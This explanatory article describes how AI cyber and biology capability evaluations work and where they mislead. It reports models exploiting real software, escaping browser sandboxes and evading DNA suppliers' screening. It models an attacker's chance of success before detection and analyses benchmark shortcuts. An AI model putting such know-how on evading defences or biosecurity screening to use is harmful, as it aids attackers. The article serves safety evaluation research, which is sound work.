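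*Cyber ranges* test whether a model can combine skills. They are simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. According to The Decoder, one of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and around 20 computers. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

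### Real systems with no planted flaw

Competition tasks and ranges contain flaws planted for the agent to find. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead uses real phones, databases, browsers and other widely used software. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or tell the model where to look, and it may not know in advance whether a solution exists.

Each challenge specifies the system, the agent's starting position and the objective, such as reading a protected file. Reaching the objective reveals a hidden value that proves success. Any route counts, including one that uses an unexpected flaw. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning when the model shouldn't have been able to see it, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections.

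Because the challenges have no known solution, Irregular estimates their difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system, its defences and how thoroughly people have already examined it. It sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands, then compares these predictions with how models perform.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. The model found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that Irregular estimates would take an experienced specialist several days to find and exploit. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe ones, so finding these flaws was not evidence of a new ability in GPT-5.6 Sol.

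Later in 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two OpenAI models on an updated set of 226 challenges.

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Total solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The improvement is large in all three lower bands, but the bands are questionable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the predictions of difficulty are poor outside the Elite band, or what makes a system hard for people differs from what makes it hard for these models. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a model that fails on Medium challenges will also fail on Hard ones.

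GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.6% to 15.0% between the two reports. Irregular warns against comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark, because Irregular adds challenges, the software changes, and new flaws become public. Even the same version can become easier over time, so Irregular recommends testing models at the same time to compare their scores.

The total of 86 also combines finding new flaws with using known ones, although Irregular distinguishes between them in the benchmark's design. Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, and a single flaw might solve several challenges that share a system, so the total doesn't equal the number of new flaws found.

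Astra's improvement was much less visible on Irregular's Atomic tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once, while Astra solved 20. Both models already did well on many of these narrower tasks, so the scores were little help in predicting how differently the models would perform on real systems.

### What a pass predicts

The tests support different predictions about what someone could do with a model.

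| Test | What a pass suggests the model can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old competition task | Solve similar puzzles, or recall published solutions | Whether it can attack real software |
| Known flaw in real software | Attack systems that still have the flaw | Whether it could have found the flaw |
| Flaw disclosed after training | Turn new public information into an attack | Whether it could have found the flaw first |
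| Multi-stage range | Combine steps on a similar undefended network | Whether it could avoid detection |
| New flaw in a real system | Find something that nobody has published | How widely the ability extends |

Finding new flaws suggests a broader ability, but a model can be dangerous without it. Many systems keep running old software after a fix is available, and a model that can only exploit published flaws can help someone attack them. A remembered method that works on an unpatched system does the same damage as one the model worked out itself, so a test result that relies on recall is still evidence of this risk.

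It can also be hard to classify a flaw as known or new. In one FrontierCyber run, the target's developers added a fix to their public source code 55 minutes before GPT-5.6 Sol began. The model found the fix, inferred that the installed version might still be vulnerable and completed the challenge about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the corrected version four days later.

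GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't discovered that flaw on its own, but a real attacker could have read the same source code, so this wasn't solution contamination in CAISI's sense. The result is good evidence that the model can exploit a flaw before most users have a fix, but weak evidence that it could have found the flaw without help.

A previously unknown flaw has no published answer, so a model that finds one cannot have looked that answer up. The same is true of a model that solves an open problem in mathematics. The model may still be using heuristics, and may have to, because no procedure can find every flaw in every program, for much the same reason that none can decide every mathematical statement. It therefore matters how many kinds of system the model's heuristics cover. One new flaw might resemble hundreds of old ones. GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in a database system, a browser's JavaScript engine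 and a mobile phone are better evidence of breadth than three flaws in the same program would be.

Attackers, like mathematicians looking for a proof, can tolerate many failures because a success is usually easy to recognise. A low success rate on FrontierCyber is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe if an attacker can examine it offline, as with a phone or a copy of a database program.

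On a network that somebody is watching, failures matter more. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm that ends the attack. If attempts are independent and can otherwise continue indefinitely, then

chance of success before an alarm = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.3. An attacker who can keep retrying without raising alarms will eventually succeed. If half of all failed attempts raise an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of eventual success falls to 46%. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents are not penalized for triggering alerts. A model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts might therefore do much worse against a well-defended company, even if the network had the same flaws.

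### Long operations and hardened targets

Irregular reported in late 2025 that models were good at individual steps of an attack but poor at long, open-ended operations. They lost track of the network and of what they had already tried, and often failed to change their plan when it wasn't working. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol still became less reliable over long tasks and when it had to make quick decisions. Errors that accumulate over many steps probably explain part of the weakness on long tasks, but they don't explain why a model keeps following a bad plan.

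Irregular had therefore found the weakness in its earlier tests, but Cybench scores alone would not have revealed it. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that capture-the-flag tasks typically test one skill at a time, while real attacks may combine several flaws. A model can score 100% on such tasks without having to run a long operation.

The tests had identified a real weakness, but forecasts of how quickly models would overcome it were too slow. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage operations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber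 capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The other weakness Irregular found was against *hardened* targets, which have several strong layers of defence. GPT-5.6 Sol showed clear limitations against them, and Irregular reports no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Astra did use a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines code from web pages. An attack on an ordinary browser would also have to escape the sandbox.

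OpenAI's results are more worrying. In expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control, starting from an ordinary user's account.

The two reports may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets may have had different defences. The experts may also have chosen more promising targets or given the model better conditions than Irregular's fixed challenges allowed.

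The difference matters because OpenAI's highest risk level for cyber capabilities, Critical, depends on success against hardened systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical. Irregular's results alone might have suggested that the model still could not succeed against hardened systems.

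## Biology evaluations: shortcuts, recall and laboratory skill

Evaluators can let a model attack a real database program on an isolated computer, but they can't responsibly let one try to make a pathogen. Most biology evaluations therefore test something related to the danger, such as knowledge of laboratory methods. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions. Experts wrote them to test knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Researchers often use the test to check whether a safeguard has removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

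### Answering without the question

Anyone who always picks the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, discovered. Random guessing gets 25%. To see how much this matters, let s be a model's score, k the share of answers it knows, and g its success rate on the rest. Then

s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

A model that scores 52.8% knows 37% of the answers if it guesses the rest at random. If it instead picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know, and this works as well on those questions as on the whole test, it knows only 13%.

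O'Brien and colleagues then gave three models the options without the questions, and the models got 50–55% right. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. All three models were right on 405 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were evidently responding to the same features of the options.

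Some of those features involve biology, since a model that knows three of the four statements are false can pick the fourth without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. On the 405 shortcut questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and a filtered one 56.8%. On the other 868, the scores were 43.2% and 33.9%. If the shortcuts had depended only on length or phrasing, removing biology documents should have made little difference to the scores on the shortcut questions.

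### Two stricter versions

The researchers made two versions of the test that are harder to game. The first drops the 405 shortcut questions. The second never shows the model the options together. It measures how probable the model finds each one as an answer, corrected for length,

score of an option = (1/length) × log p(option | question)

and counts the option with the highest score as the model's answer. This version leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer.

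| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Shortcuts removed | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Filtered 6.9B model | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | about 25% |

The lower scores don't measure exactly how much the shortcuts helped. Dropping questions that three models answered correctly also removes easy questions. Hiding the options can lower a model's score even when it has learned the fact, because it would word the answer differently. The format still clearly matters, since Llama scores higher than Tulu when the options are visible and lower when they are hidden.

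The choice of test version could change the conclusion about a safeguard. The filtered model scores well above 25% on the full test, so it seems to have kept a good deal of knowledge. But it scores lower than a rule of always choosing the longest answer, and it does no better than chance when the options are hidden.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models more ignorant, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false statements shouldn't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit heuristics in the tests.

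### Counting letters in DNA

Tests of models that read DNA or protein sequences can have a similar flaw. Suppose a test asks which stretches of DNA have some function, and the letters G and C make up 60% of the functional stretches but 40% of the others. In sequences of 100 letters, a program that answers "functional" whenever G and C exceed half would be right about 97% of the time if the letters were independent. If the functional stretches were also longer, a program could do well by measuring length alone. Matching the two groups for length and composition would remove both shortcuts. Publishing the simple programs' scores next to the model's would at least reveal them.

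A model may also solve a problem by recalling the answer. On protein-structure problems like those in early rounds of CASP, a long-running prediction contest, general-purpose models have recently beaten the best automated methods of that time. The answers to those problems have been public for many years. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang investigated whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, checked its reasoning for signs of memorization, and concluded that it relied on recall.

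### Selecting every true statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology experiments, with questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

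The experts who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Virologists scored 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while the best model scored 43.8% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). That model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the experts (METR, 2026).

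The marking makes such differences look large because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, just as one wrong move ruins a Tower of Hanoi solution. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, a person who judges about 74% of statements correctly scores 22%, and a model that judges about 85% correctly scores 44%.

The defence against searching seems to work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who could use the web but not language models scored only 5.1%. But a model may have learned the answer from a troubleshooting guide that a novice wouldn't know how to find.

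Models can also use heuristics in this format. Picking the longest option no longer works, but a model can still judge each statement by its wording, for example by rejecting sweeping claims. Giving models the statements without the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did for WMDP, would show how well they can score from wording alone. The statements also help models by listing the possible explanations, whereas someone whose experiment has failed has to think of them.

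Many published scores also cover only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports results for only 107 of the 279 questions, leaving out the 172 that need an image. Such a score doesn't measure whether a model can spot what is wrong in a photograph of a cell culture.

### Agents that design and automate experiments

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) replaces multiple choice with tasks that an agent completes using software. It tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer piece, designing fragments that get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to join fragments. A program checks whether each result meets the specifications, so an agent can't succeed by picking a plausible option.

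| Task | Experts' mean score | Web search allowed | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 33% (12 experts) | No | Yes |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 22% (13) | Yes | No |
| Programming the robot | 20% (9) | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task. The models did worst on the one task with no published method. They may rely heavily on known methods, but that task may also be harder.

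Some of these comparisons are weaker than they seem. Three models, including Opus 4.6, refused to try getting past suppliers' checks in every attempt, so their ability to do so is unknown. Opus 4.6 also refused the fragment design task in more than half of its attempts, and the perfect score ignores refusals. The experts had at most five hours per task and used nearly all of it on average, so some may have run out of time.

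A model that searches the web during the robot task can find the robot's programming manual and sample code. A real user could do the same, so this isn't cheating, but success may then require only small changes to an existing script. Each task has at most ten variations, so a model trained on material about the benchmark could also learn a recipe that covers them all.

The researchers tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a script from photographs of the equipment and a kit's instructions. A person set up the equipment and passed on any error messages, and the robot did the pipetting. It assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. With only three trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, but the experiments do show that a model's output can work outside a simulator with this human help.

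### What novices gain on written tests

Neither kind of test includes the person who might misuse the model. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the web. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Forty-seven people who could program did the longer computer tasks, each in one condition.

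Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without and 22.2% for experts.

On many tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. In a test of molecular biology, the models alone averaged 49.2%, about twice the 25.3% average for novices using them. Novices with models beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, but that result is less convincing because a few participants found the questions online and the researchers stopped using the test early.

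Models gave no measurable advantage in a long virology task for which both groups received the key scientific paper. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper already contained the information a model would otherwise have helped participants find. That explanation is uncertain because an omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.

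### A trial in a laboratory

Before 2026, public studies of novices doing hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had been short. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

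Participants had to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus.

| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76) | Ratio, with 95% interval |
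|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference in the first row is between four people and five. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. The interval is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

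Other measures favoured the participants with access to the models. They succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and tended to get further through the steps of every task. In a statistical model, the probability that access helped with progress ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The researchers chose the pooled estimate in the last row after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. It still makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these models and users.

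On written tests, the same generation of models beat specialists on the VCT and raised novices' scores more than fivefold, yet the models had no clear effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work. The comparison isn't exact, because the written tests gave credit for each answer, while the main laboratory outcome required success at three tasks in a row. If the tasks were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, only 12.5% of people would complete all three. A modest benefit on each task might therefore be hard to detect in the share of people who complete all three.

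### The model's mistakes and the user's

People first attributed the small effect to *tacit knowledge*, which a model can't put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to keep equipment sterile or what healthy cells look like. People also seem to have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, although the models could read images. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone evidently didn't help.

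A later analysis attributes some of the lack of improvement to the models. Researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrates on DNA assembly, the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models did not have the higher success rate. Before starting, participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. These choices can be made entirely on a computer, so they require no manual skill.

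The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory.

| Stage, in the group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
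| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

Some participants may also have ended up with a wrong plan because they left out information the model needed or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and handled poor prompts badly, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. It is therefore risky to treat the trial's result as a lasting limit on what novices can do with AI.

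A trial could separate the causes more clearly by adding a third group that receives a correct written plan. That group's failures would show how much depends on laboratory skill. Comparing its results with those of people who had to get their plan from a model would show how much is lost through bad advice and poor use of the model. Giving the participants' own prompts to a newer model would then help separate the effect of bad advice from that of poor use.

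### When a remembered answer is enough

In most of the cases so far, evidence of recall made a score less impressive. A memorized patch for an old bug, for example, is little help with new code. But a laboratory method works for anyone who carries it out properly, however the model learned it. If the information itself is dangerous, accurate recall may be all that a malicious person needs. Showing that a high score comes from memory therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. The same is true in cybersecurity, where a memorized attack still works on software that nobody has updated.

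This argument applies to recall but not to every shortcut. A model that gets a question right only by picking the longest option can't supply the answer when a user asks an open question. Removing questions that models can answer from the wording of the options therefore makes a biology test a better measure of danger. Removing questions whose answers the model has memorized could make it a worse one. Changing the details of a question helps detect recall in mathematics, but in biology it could understate the risk if the original answer is the dangerous one.

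Similar reasoning applies to models that generate DNA sequences. Chan and colleagues describe work in which the model Evo 2 produced working genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, but only ones close to known sequences. This similarity counts against the model's originality but doesn't remove the safety concern.

One objection is that the information is already public. O'Brien and colleagues note that where a search tool can find the dangerous material, a person could use the tool without the model. What matters is then

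added risk from recall = (chance that the user gets correct information with the model) − (chance without it)

The difference is close to zero for a fact on the first page of search results, but it can be large for an answer scattered across specialist papers, even if all of it is public. The novices scored much higher on the VCT with models, which is direct evidence of such a difference on harmless questions.

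Removing knowledge from a model helps only if the user can't supply it. The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment did badly on questions about biology papers when they had to answer from memory, but did well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Such a model would score low on a test of recall, but it could still read, and so could help someone who already had the right document.

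### Failures that nobody has written down

The usual reply is that getting instructions is easier than making an experiment work. Experiments fail for reasons that no protocol mentions, and someone who can't work out what went wrong will get stuck. On this view, a model is dangerous only if it can diagnose unfamiliar problems, and recall helps little with that.

Some recent tests support the premise that deciding what to do next in a laboratory is hard for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories. The agents receive the evidence available at the time and must say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed,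 so their difficulty was in recognising what mattered.

These scores come from only one attempt by each agent at each task, and the criteria reward what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only good choice. The tasks come from drug discovery and genomics, not work with pathogens. OpenAI has since published BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built from figures in scientific papers can miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day.

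Whether a malicious person needs this kind of judgment is a separate question. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Time needed to learn it |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
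| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, accept that the need for expert judgment is a barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to serious harm needs only the basic skills near the top of the table. If so, a model that can recall the documented fixes for common failures might be enough, even if it can't help with new ones.

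The laboratory trial gives each side some support. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard without a teacher. That fits the view that beginners can pick up manual skills quickly. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though the organizers provided the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. The trial lasted eight weeks, which is at the short end of the times in the table, so it can't show what a determined person could do in a year.

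Assessments from 2026 differ on how much AI helps with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, for users with different levels of expertise. People with university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues expect trials with newer models to find larger effects. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are changing.
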